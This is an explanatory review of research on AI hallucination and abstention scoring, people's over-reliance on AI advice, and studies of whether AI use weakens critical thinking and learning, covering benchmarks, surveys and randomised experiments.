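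Kalai and colleagues tested this on four models, using 4,326 factual questions and a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. It gave the first answer if they did and abstained if they didn't. The table shows the average scores they reported, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Usual scoring, no check | Usual scoring, with check | Stated one-point penalty, no check | Stated one-point penalty, with check |
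|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check reduced wrong answers from every model, but it also lowered every model's score under the usual scoring, so a developer who wanted a high ranking would have a reason to leave it out. It raised every score under the stated penalty. When a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check and would have done better by declining every question. The July participants who had the AI and money at stake also answered when they would have done better to decline.

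The models did abstain more as the stated penalty rose, so developers and even users can change how often a model declines to answer, whatever it lacks internally. That bears on the July researchers' argument that a language model has to produce some output for every question. The paper's evidence about causes is weaker. It shows that guessing raises benchmark scores and that a sensible fix scores poorly, but nobody has trained the same model under both kinds of scoring to measure the difference.

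### How much current models guess

Some tests do penalise mistakes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs one called AA-Omniscience, which asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and stays the same when the model declines to answer. According to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), the test also counts towards its main ranking of models, so wrong guesses can now lower a model's place on at least one prominent leaderboard.

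The firm also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined).

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not answer correctly, not among all its answers. A model that gets 90 of 100 questions right, gets 6 wrong and declines 4 has a hallucination rate of 60%. A model that gets 20 right, gets 8 wrong and declines 72 has a rate of 10%, though it gives more wrong answers.

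Models now differ widely on this measure. In the October results, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 4% and its Gemini 4 Carbon 11%, both on the "high" setting for how much a model reasons before answering. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both on the "max" setting. Astra still came second in the firm's main ranking, so a model that guesses can place near the top despite a penalty on one of several tests. OpenAI has done its own research on the problem, but its latest models still guess more than half the time.

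A model that guesses more can also answer more questions correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, at its max setting, got the most questions right in the October results, 68%, but its net score was 46. It must have got about 22% wrong, so its hallucination rate was about 69%, higher than Astra's. Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that it got about 59% right and less than 5% wrong.

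For someone copying an AI's answers, its mistakes matter more than its accuracy ranking. When Carbon gave a complete answer, it was right about 93% of the time, compared with about 76% for Fable 5.1. Under the July study's payment rule, someone who copied Carbon and left a blank whenever it declined would earn 5.4 cents per question, while someone who did the same with Fable 5.1 would earn 4.6 cents.

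These results don't show how the models would handle film trivia, which the test doesn't cover. The three chatbots in the July study's supplement answered every question, including the five they got wrong.

### What people do when an AI declines

If an AI declines some questions, people might assume it answers only when it is sure, and so follow the answers it does give more readily. That would help if those answers were nearly always right, but it would be harmful if many were made up.

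In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) tested how AI abstention affects people's willingness to take advice. They recruited 600 people through Prolific and analysed the 455 who passed attention and comprehension checks. Each person made eight personal finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good and the rest clearly worse. Participants chose an option, rated their confidence, read the AI's message and then kept or changed their choice. They never learned whether they or the AI had been right.

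For 213 people, the AI gave advice on all eight decisions. For the other 242, it displayed "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers told this group that the AI would offer advice when it judged this would help, but they picked the two decisions at random. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen, and the researchers counted how often people switched to it.

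| Participants' view of their own financial skill | Switched when the AI always advised | Switched when the AI had sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Lower (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

When the AI declined to answer some questions, people who thought highly of their own skill became more willing to take the advice it did give. Everyone else became slightly less willing, but that drop was small enough to be due to chance. The difference between the two effects was statistically significant (*p* = .016). Across all participants the effects cancelled out, and people switched answers about 64% of the time with or without an AI that abstained.

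The rise among self-rated experts doesn't seem to reflect greater trust. Participants also rated their confidence in each recommendation, and abstention did not reliably raise those ratings for self-rated experts compared with everyone else. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest instead that people who already have a firm view find it tiring to weigh advice, and that occasional abstentions give them a rest. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes abstained (2.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.6). But the researchers estimate that this accounts for only about 2 percentage points of the rise, so most of it remains unexplained.

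Most July participants knew little about the films, so they were probably more like the people who rated their skill lower. Those people took the AI's advice about 70% of the time, whether or not it had ever declined to answer. If the same is true for film questions, an AI that declined half the time and made up answers the rest of the time would still mislead participants on the half it answered.

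The experiment can't show how people respond to an AI that declines for good reason. The AI's advice was always sound, and it declined at random, regardless of how hard the decision was. A real system would ideally decline when it was likely to be wrong. Its remaining answers would then be better, and users would have reason to trust them more. Companies may still hesitate to build such a system, because earlier studies that Wolczynski and colleagues review found that refusals frustrate users.

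### Answers that come with a warning

An AI can also give an answer and show how reliable that answer is likely to be. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a suggestion from what they took to be an AI and could change their answers. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that half were right, and had labelled them as made with high, moderate or slight confidence.

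On eight puzzles, the label was a good guide, showing high confidence beside a right answer or low confidence beside a wrong one. On seven, it was misleading, showing high confidence beside a wrong answer or low confidence beside a right one. The other five were labeled moderate. After people saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with good labels and by only 2 points on those with misleading labels.

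People relied more on advice labelled highly confident, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers scored how strongly wrong advice pulled people away from a right answer, and the score was 0.46 when the system sounded highly confident and 0.14 when it sounded only slightly confident. Their score for resistance to right advice was about 0.5 at high confidence and 6 at low. Every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of these gaps. Still, a label seems to be only as useful as it is accurate. "Slightly confident" beside the imaginary monkey would probably have made some July participants think again, while "highly confident" could have made matters worse.

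Chatbots more often express doubt in words. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to read an AI's explanations and judge how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the accuracy of answers with the models' standard explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal estimate of how likely it was to be right, people's judgments became more accurate. This supports the July researchers' suspicion that fluent detail adds to an answer's appeal.

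An AI's admission of doubt may also have more effect in the first person. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim et al., 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine. When its answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still followed some of its wrong answers. An impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

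A hedged answer would also help to separate the two readings of the July study. If the AI declined to answer, nobody would have an answer to copy, whatever their threshold for answering. But suppose the AI's output is "I'm not sure, but I think it was a monkey", and a man takes this to mean a 30% chance of being right. That is too low to justify copying the answer under the study's payment rule. If he merely overestimates AI in general, the warning should bring him back to "I don't know". If having an answer on the screen has lowered his threshold, he may type "monkey" anyway. The researchers would need to compare him with equally unsure people working alone, since many of them also answered against the odds.

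### Whether users' habits matter more

An AI's admissions of uncertainty won't help someone who doesn't read them. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes reliance as depending on how likely people think the model is to be right, how likely they think they are to be right themselves, and what they stand to gain or lose. A more candid AI mainly improves people's judgment of the model, while the other two factors depend on the user and the situation.

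One common proposal is AI literacy, an understanding of how these systems work and where they fail. General technical knowledge may not be enough, since people who had more of it judged their own performance less accurately in the study that Renstrom discussed for WBUR. It might work better to teach a specific rule implied by Kalai and colleagues' analysis, which anyone could learn: to be most suspicious of details that few people are likely to have written down. Someone using this rule could trust a chatbot to name the capital of Australia but doubt its answer about a cartoon character's pet.

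People could also answer before they see the advice. A woman who has already written "cat" will notice that "monkey" contradicts her. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this idea with 199 people who were choosing ways to cut the carbohydrates in a meal. Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and others saw it only if they asked. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation immediately, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) also concludes that such measures may reduce over-reliance but require more effort. Some tutoring systems go further and withhold the answer altogether.

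Answering before seeing the AI's advice is not a strong safeguard by itself. Fregosi's participants all answered first, and confident wrong advice still led some of them to abandon a right answer. Wolczynski's participants also answered first, yet those who rated their own skill lower switched 73% of the time when the AI always advised. The advice was good, so switching was not a mistake, but it shows how easily people give up a choice they have just made. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice first, so neither can show how much answering first helped.

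Checking an answer elsewhere would have exposed the monkey, but having an AI seems to make people check less. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites an experiment in which people with access to an AI fact-checked significantly less when answering medical questions, and did worse. Links to sources make checking easier. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 308 people, who relied less on wrong answers when the AI supplied sources. Yet *Signals, Evidence, and Context* warns that citations can raise trust even when they barely support the answer. A reader who sees the official *Asterix* website cited may feel reassured without opening it.

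Almost none of this research measured whether people say "I don't know". Fregosi's participants had to pick one of five answers, and Wolczynski's had to pick a financial option. A remedy could improve people's answers without making them more willing to say "I don't know". Researchers have tested only one of these remedies, putting money at stake, for its effect on whether people suspend judgment. In the July study, it raised the rate of suspending judgment among people with the AI by about 6 percentage points at most.

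The July data may already contain a rough test of AI abstention. In Study 1a, some requests to the live model failed, which left people with no answer to copy. If the public files record which requests failed, an analyst could count how often people typed "I don't know" on those questions. A rate close to the baseline group's 36% would suggest that people become willing to admit ignorance again as soon as the AI gives no answer, while a much lower rate would suggest that using the AI on earlier questions had made answering a habit. A proper test would need an AI that outputs "I don't know" on the questions it cannot answer, because an error message is not an admission of ignorance.

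## What surveys say about regular AI use and critical thinking

Marcoccia and colleagues observed each person for the few minutes it took to answer six questions. TechRadar's headline about harm to "our critical thinking skills" suggests a slower, more lasting effect, and evidence for that has to come from people who use AI regularly. Much of it comes from surveys that ask people how much they use AI and how carefully they think.

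### Gerlich's survey of 666 people

In *AI Tools in Society* (2025), Michael Gerlich of SBS Swiss Business School reported that people who used AI tools more often had weaker critical thinking. He recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom through social media and gave them a 23-item questionnaire. For the eight items that measured critical thinking, people rated things such as how often they compared several sources and how confident they were that they could tell fake news from real news.

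None of the eight items has a right answer. Gerlich says they draw partly on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, a test in which people evaluate arguments and design experiments, but the questionnaire includes no tasks of that kind. The survey's "critical thinking score" is therefore based on how people describe their own habits. If AI makes people overconfident, regular users might overrate their ability to spot fake news, and the survey would understate the harm.

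The survey could also overstate the harm, because four of its eight items mention AI. In one, people say whether they question the assumptions behind information from AI tools. Someone who trusts a chatbot enough to use it every day will probably score low on that item, even if they read a rental contract as critically as anyone else. So some of the link between AI use and less critical thinking comes from the choice of questions.

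Gerlich reports the correlation between AI use and critical thinking as −0.68 in one table and −0.49 in another, where 0 means no link and −1 means a perfect one in which more AI use always goes with lower scores. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other can account for, which is 46% for the first figure and 24% for the second. Gerlich doesn't explain the difference. The lower figure may be for a single survey item, on how often people evaluate their sources, because Gerlich gives −0.494 for that item alone in the text.

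Gerlich also estimated that cognitive offloading accounted for about 60% of the link. But the offloading questions were about search engines, smartphones and other digital devices, not chatbots. One was whether finding information had become faster than in the past, and someone could agree with that without offloading anything.

In September 2025 the journal published Gerlich's *Correction* (2025) because one table had duplicated another. Gerlich states that the conclusions are unaffected, and the main correlation doesn't depend on either table. But the correction didn't fix the table that Gerlich cites as showing that critical thinking scores differ with AI use. That table has no row for AI use. Its figures for education and gender also exactly match those in the corrected table, which covers how often people read books, solve puzzles or debate, so they are very unlikely to be right for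 both.

### Less effort at work

For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used AI at work at least once a week. Participants gave 936 examples of real tasks they had used AI for, such as drafting a leaflet for diabetic patients or fixing code. For each task, they said whether they had thought critically and whether six kinds of thinking had taken more or less effort than without AI. The table shows their answers, leaving out cases where they considered a kind of thinking irrelevant.

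| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Organising and summarising ideas | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

AI saved people the least effort in judging quality, the activity closest to deciding whether to believe a chatbot. Some people had to work harder at it, including a lawyer who used ChatGPT to find relevant laws and reported spending valuable time checking for ones it had made up.

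Less effort doesn't necessarily mean worse thinking. Someone who asks an AI to sort her notes may think just as hard about what they mean. Lee and colleagues also found that some participants mistook an easier task for less critical thinking, especially when they were happy with the AI's answer. Everyone surveyed used AI, so the survey had no comparison group of people who don't.

People said they had thought critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to say so when they were confident that the AI could do the task. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale went with roughly half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Halving the odds would mean, for example, a drop from 60% of tasks to about 43%.

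Respondents' general trust in AI made no detectable difference to whether they reported thinking critically. They seem to have thought less critically only when they trusted AI with a particular task, such as making a passage sound more professional. People would behave this way if their trust were reasonable, but nobody checked whether the AI had done those tasks well.

A headline in Fortune made this sound much more alarming. *AI might already be warping our brains* (Berger, 2025) presented "atrophied and unprepared" as the study's warning about our judgment. Lee and colleagues use those words in their introduction to summarise Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people too little practice to cope when something goes wrong. They didn't measure whether anyone's judgment had atrophied.

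### Students who use AI more and reflect less

In *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities about their coursework habits. The students rated how much they reflected on their own understanding, how much they needed to know why something worked, and how critically they thought. They also rated their trust in AI and how routinely they used it. The answers, collected between April and June 2025, were all self-reported.

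Students who used AI more rated themselves lower on all three habits. In the researchers' statistical model, the coefficients were −0.66 for reflection, −0.41 for critical thinking and −0.21 for the need to understand. The reflection coefficient means that when a student's AI use was one standard deviation above average, the model predicted reflection 0.66 standard deviations below average. The pattern was similar for newer and more advanced students, and for those with more or less experience of AI.

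Students who trusted AI more also used it more, with a coefficient of 0.64. Multiplying the coefficients along the path gives the link from trust to reflection by way of use:

0.64 × (−0.66) = −0.42.

The paper reports −0.39 with a margin of error from −0.54 to −0.45, which doesn't include −0.39. Two other ranges are missing their minus signs. These errors don't remove the pattern, but the precise figures need checking.

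Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that AI use may start a "cognitive debt cycle", in which students who hand over their thinking get worse at it and then need AI even more. They acknowledge that they found associations, not causes. But they also describe the need for understanding as a stable difference between people. If it is stable, a few terms of using ChatGPT are unlikely to have lowered it much, and it is more plausible that students who already cared little about why a formula works were quicker to let an AI apply it.

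### Which came first

This is the problem of reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Imagine 100 students, half of whom enjoy effortful thinking and score 80 on a test of it. The other half dislike it and score 60. Now a chatbot appears, and it changes nobody's score. Ten of the students who enjoy thinking use it daily, along with 40 of those who don't. The average score among daily users is

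(10 × 80 + 40 × 60) / 50 = 64,

and among everyone else it is

(40 × 80 + 10 × 60) / 50 = 76.

A survey would find daily users 12 points behind, even though AI had done no harm. If AI had lowered the scores of 50 equally able students from 76 to 64, the averages would be the same. A larger survey couldn't show which had happened, because it would only measure the 12-point gap more precisely.

Gerlich also interviewed 50 participants, and some of them described how their existing habits, attitudes or lack of skill influenced their use of AI. One older participant wanted to stay able to analyse things independently, and so avoided relying on AI. A high-school graduate who lacked "the time or skills" to check AI's answers trusted them. Other participants felt that AI was making them worse at thinking. They may be right, but nobody tested whether they were.

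Another factor, such as age, could also influence both AI use and critical thinking scores. In Gerlich's survey, people aged 17 to 25 used AI the most and had the lowest critical thinking scores. AI may have affected them most, or people may become more careful with sources as they get older, and older people may just happen to use AI less. Gerlich's main regression adjusts for education, but the published table has no term for age.

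### How software students lost and regained their judgment

*Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of how reliance can develop. It draws on three surveys and four focus groups with 43 students on a software course at the University of Victoria in Canada. The students spent a semester designing and building a web application in teams, and their teachers encouraged them to use AI.

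Many students had never used the programming language or tools the project required, and they had tight deadlines. They asked AI to get them started, and some ended up with code they couldn't understand. When it broke, they asked AI to repair it, and one student who was stuck switched to another AI model. A moderator asked one group what they did with information from AI that they couldn't check. One student answered "I would try to keep going", another said "Cross your fingers", and four more nodded.

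That is close to what Marcoccia and colleagues found, except that these students had to deliver software, so they couldn't leave a blank and move on. They were also aware of their lack of knowledge. One said nobody in the team felt they knew more than the AI, so there seemed to be no reason not to trust it. Others said they felt ashamed or that the finished work didn't feel like theirs.

These students lacked knowledge before they relied on AI, and relying on it then gave them little chance to learn what they were missing. So the cycle that Choudhuri and colleagues suspect may be real even if AI didn't start it. Students who already knew the tools had a different experience. One, who had used almost the same tools in a work placement, reviewed all the code the AI produced.

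Some students regained control during the course. After students complained, the teachers relaxed the deadlines, and halfway through the course they gave a lecture and a lab on working with AI. One student wrote that the lighter workload left time to research things instead of just asking AI to do them. Others began having the AI work in small steps they could test. If students can recover within a semester, at least part of what they had lost was the time or willingness to think rather than the ability to do so.

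These are accounts from one course, with no comparison class that worked without AI. Cassee and colleagues didn't set out to count how many students surrendered their judgment. The teaching staff left out teams with serious conflicts or members who hadn't contributed, so the focus groups may have missed some of the worst experiences.

The study also gives a reason to doubt questionnaires. Students repeatedly denied that AI had made design decisions for them, but one described asking it which files the system needed and what to put in them, which settles much of the design. The surrender was evident only when students described their work in their own words, not in their answers to the surveys' fixed-choice questions. The main results from Gerlich and from Choudhuri and colleagues also rely on fixed-choice questions, so both studies may have missed similar behaviour.

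### Admitting ignorance at work

Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit 'I don't know'* (2026) describes a survey of 10,417 working adults by the vendor Use.ai, in which 56% said AI made it feel riskier to admit not knowing something at work. The figure was 71% among those aged 18 to 29 and 44% among those 45 and over. About half said colleagues or managers expected them to ask an AI before asking a person.

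This survey comes from a vendor, and it concerns reputation rather than knowledge. A junior accountant who keeps quiet in a meeting because "you could have asked ChatGPT" still knows that she doesn't know the answer, but admitting it now does more harm to her reputation. In the same survey, 37% said they had pretended to know something in the previous six months, but without a figure from before chatbots, nobody can tell how much of that is new.

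### Weak critical thinking before chatbots

People were poor at questioning what they read and heard long before they could ask an AI. In 1910 the philosopher John Dewey, whom Choudhuri and colleagues quote, wrote that people have to overcome a habit of accepting ideas unquestioned before they can reflect. In more recent experiments on AI advice, people working without a chatbot got more than half of Shaw and Nave's puzzles wrong, and the July study's baseline groups lost money by answering when they shouldn't have.

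People have long worried about new tools. Lee and colleagues mention that Socrates objected to writing and that arithmetic teachers objected to calculators, but they add that improper use of technology can and does weaken abilities worth keeping.

This history is a good reason not to blame AI for every careless answer, but AI could still make weak critical thinking worse. A student who has always skimmed her textbooks may learn even less once a chatbot writes her summaries. To test this, researchers would need to measure the same people before and after they start using AI, or randomly assign who uses it. Gerlich recommends both kinds of study, but none of these three surveys used either method.

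## What happens when people are tested without AI

To find out whether AI weakens people's thinking, researchers can randomly assign some people to work with it, then take it away and give everyone the same test. Random assignment addresses the reverse causation that undermines the surveys. The AI has to be taken away because a score earned with its help shows what the person and the AI can do together. A student who gets full marks on her algebra homework with a chatbot open may understand all of the algebra or none of it.

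Comparing scores on work done with and without AI is not enough to isolate AI's effect. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes students who scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than on supervised exams where they couldn't. But assignments and exams also differ in format, stakes and timing, so the gap may have little to do with AI.

The control group, the people without AI, may also score higher because they improved. If they practised while the AI group copied answers, they should do better on the test even if the AI group is no worse at the task than before.

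### Fractions and reading after a few minutes with AI

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people recruited through Prolific. In the first, participants worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones like 5/6 − 1/3. The AI group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given GPT-5 every solution beforehand, so participants could get the correct answer just by typing "answer?". The AI group then lost access without warning and did the last three problems alone. The control group did all 15 without AI. Both groups saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, so the control group got some teaching as well as practice.

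On the last three problems, the AI group solved 57% and the controls 74%. To compare this gap with gaps on other tests, researchers divide it by the standard deviation of the scores. The result is an effect size, called *d*:

*d* = (0.57 − 0.74) / 0.38 = −0.45.

If scores followed a bell curve, this would put the average person in the AI group at about the 33rd percentile of the control group.

But the groups were no longer fully comparable by then. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with the AI could solve enough by copying its answers. After this exclusion and an attention check, the control group had lost 43 of its 163 members (26%) and the AI group 6 of its 191 (3%). The AI group therefore probably kept more people who were bad at fractions to begin with.

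The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by giving everyone three easy problems before the AI appeared and excluding people based on their answers to those. The controls also had a sidebar, which showed worked solutions to the easy problems and disappeared before the test. This time both groups lost about 12% of their members, and the effect was less than half as large, at −0.20. The third experiment replaced fractions with reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The controls' sidebar contained general test-taking tips, and the effect was −0.42.

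The table shows what people did on the three test problems in each experiment. The last column covers the problems they neither solved nor skipped.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 23% |
| 1: fractions | Control | 74% | 11% | 15% |
| 2: fractions | AI | 71% | 10% | 19% |
| 2: fractions | Control | 77% | 7% | 16% |
| 3: reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 16% |
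| 3: reading | Control | 89% | 1% | 10% |

About half of the drop in solved problems came from more skipping and half from more wrong answers. The rise in skipping was statistically significant in the first and third experiments but not in the second, which was the largest (*p* = .239).

Skipping is the closest thing in these experiments to suspending judgment, and people who had just lost access to an AI skipped more than the controls did. So a short session with AI doesn't seem to make people unwilling to leave an answer blank.

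This is weak evidence of greater intellectual honesty, though. Participants weren't penalized for wrong answers and their payment was fixed, so Liu and colleagues interpret a skip as giving up. Someone who skips (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6 may know how to solve it but not feel like doing it. Some of the "I don't know" answers in the July study may also reflect a lack of effort, since typing "idk" is a quick way to get through a survey.

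The AI's advice in these experiments was always right, unlike in the July study, so bad information can't explain the results. They may depend instead on what people asked the AI for. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly used the AI to get answers. They solved 65% of the test problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

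People chose for themselves how to use the AI, however, so those who asked for hints may already have differed from those who asked for answers. The 37 people who said they hadn't used the AI at all solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than the controls, although both groups had worked without it. AI can't have caused that gap, which probably reflects the kind of person who turns down available answers.

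### Programmers learning a new tool

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested people learning something they might use at work. The study took place at Anthropic, though its AI assistant used OpenAI's GPT-4o. Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers two tasks with Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) that helps a program do several things at once. None of the programmers had used Trio before. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other parts of the program run.

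Half the programmers had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. The control group had the same instructions and could search the web. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for the task and then took a quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they understood Trio's concepts, could read code that used it and could find errors in that code.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, an effect size of −0.74. The researchers call this a difference of 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15%. Because the study had only 52 people, the estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to −1.3. An earlier pilot with 20 people had found a larger effect, −1.7. Liu and colleagues' first estimate for fractions was also larger than their later one.

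The AI didn't make people reliably faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for it. It did help people finish, since everyone who had it completed both tasks, while four of the 26 people in the control group ran out of time on the second.

Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they ran into more errors. The typical person in that group had three, and the typical AI user had one. The control group's errors were also more often about how Trio works, and they had to resolve these themselves. The largest gap on the quiz was in finding errors, the skill a programmer needs to check AI-written code.

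The researchers watched recordings of people's screens and sorted the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
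| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The two people in the bottom row used the AI in almost the same way as the four in the top row, but then asked about the code they had been given. Their 86% is high, but it comes from only two people, and they chose to work that way. Programmers who are curious about how code works might have scored well however they had used the AI.

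All participants received a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, so copying the AI's code was reasonable for this task. An employee who will have to maintain the code has more reason to understand it.

Research of this kind is difficult because participants may use AI when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's pilots on their first recruitment platform, 35% of people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did so after an explicit warning. The researchers moved to another platform and checked screen recordings. Liu and colleagues, whose participants also worked online, asked them not to use AI during the test. Undetected cheating could have made the effects they measured look smaller or larger, depending on which group cheated more.

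### Spotting fake news with and without a chatbot

Telling real news from fake is much closer to what most people mean by critical thinking. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, 2025) followed 67 people through three sessions, two weeks apart. In each session, people judged four news headlines with pictures, two real and two fake. They then discussed the headlines with a chatbot, which argued against wrong answers and supported right ones, and judged them again. Finally, they judged new headlines alone.

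With the chatbot's help, accuracy rose by 21 percentage points on average. But when people judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all the decline was on fake items.

Every participant used the chatbot, so there is no control group. People may have been tired or bored by their third 40-minute session, or the later items may have been harder. The researchers acknowledge that they need a group doing the same task without AI to tell whether the chatbot was responsible.

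The scores from the start of each session are better evidence of a lasting effect, because by then people had gone two weeks without the study's chatbot. These scores were 6.8 points lower in the last session than in the first, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been a real decline or none at all. If people had lost much of their ability to spot fakes, they should have scored much lower at the start of the session as well as at the end. Rani and colleagues suggest that short-term dependence or fatigue explains part of the steeper fall in the end-of-session scores.

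After three sessions with a chatbot that explained which items were fake and why, participants showed no measurable improvement on new items. Many didn't notice this. The researchers classed 18 of the 67 participants as initial sceptics who came to believe the AI had taught them something.

MIT Media Lab's *Does using AI help us learn or just get quick answers?*, a summary for the public, goes further, saying some people got worse the more they used chatbots. But all participants attended the same three sessions, so the study couldn't compare heavy users with light ones.

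The summary also recommends chatbots that ask guiding questions, because people whose chatbot did so were better at spotting fakes alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). But guiding questions correlated more strongly (0.46) with how well people did *before* talking to the chatbot in each session, which that session's questions can't have affected. Questions in earlier sessions might have helped, but it is at least as likely that people who were already good at the task had different conversations. The chatbot was instructed to respond differently to right and wrong answers, which made such differences almost inevitable.

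### Essays and brain recordings

The study that did most to popularise the idea that AI damages the mind also came from the MIT Media Lab. *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 54 people as they wrote essays. A third used a language model, a third used a search engine, and the control group wrote without tools. Each person kept to the same method for three sessions.

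The researchers measured connectivity, which is how strongly the signals at two electrodes are related. Connectivity was highest among people writing without tools and lowest among people using the language model, who also had trouble quoting from their own essays.

These findings from the first three sessions concern people who still had the AI. People predictably put in less effort when they have help, and this doesn't show how well they would later work without it. The quoting result is also unsurprising, because sentences that somebody else wrote are hard to remember.

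Only the fourth session tested people without the AI they had been using. Former users of the language model wrote alone, while people who had written alone got the language model. The former users had weaker connectivity in two frequency bands, which the researchers interpret as a lingering lack of engagement and part of the "cognitive debt" in their title. But only 18 people took part in that session, split between the two groups.

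In a comment on the preprint by Kosmyna and colleagues, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) estimate that a study of this design would need about 159 participants. They also couldn't work out how the preprint allowed for the number of statistical tests, which may have been as many as 1,000. At the usual threshold of .05, 1,000 tests would produce about 50 "significant" results even if the groups didn't differ.

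For the fourth session, one page of the preprint reports that the former AI users quoted their essays more accurately than the people who had just switched to AI, while the discussion reports the opposite. Participants were also writing about topics they had met before, and no group kept the same tool on a familiar topic, so any change could come from the repeated topic as well as from the switch. In the earlier sessions, people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used nothing, which doesn't fit the simple idea that every outside aid creates cognitive debt.

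Stanković and colleagues add that weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking, because it could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation. The study is a reasonable start on a hard question, and its critics praise it as one, but it can't support the claim that ChatGPT harms the brain.

### When the AI gives hints instead of answers

If people learn less because AI does the work for them, an AI that refuses to do the work should be less harmful. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested this on school mathematics in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school took part in four 90-minute sessions.

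In the preprint *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, pupils first practised problems and then took an exam without any help. During practice, everyone had their course notes and textbook, and the control group had nothing else. A second group also had GPT Base, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT. The third group instead had GPT Tutor, which used the same underlying model but gave hints. The researchers wrote GPT Tutor's instructions with help from teachers.

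| Group | Practice score compared with controls | Exam score compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

These are relative differences. If the controls averaged 60 marks on the exam, 17% lower would be about 50.

Pupils who used GPT Tutor avoided the loss, but their large advantage in practice had disappeared by the exam. A parent or teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both groups were making rapid progress. Pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of Bastani's university.

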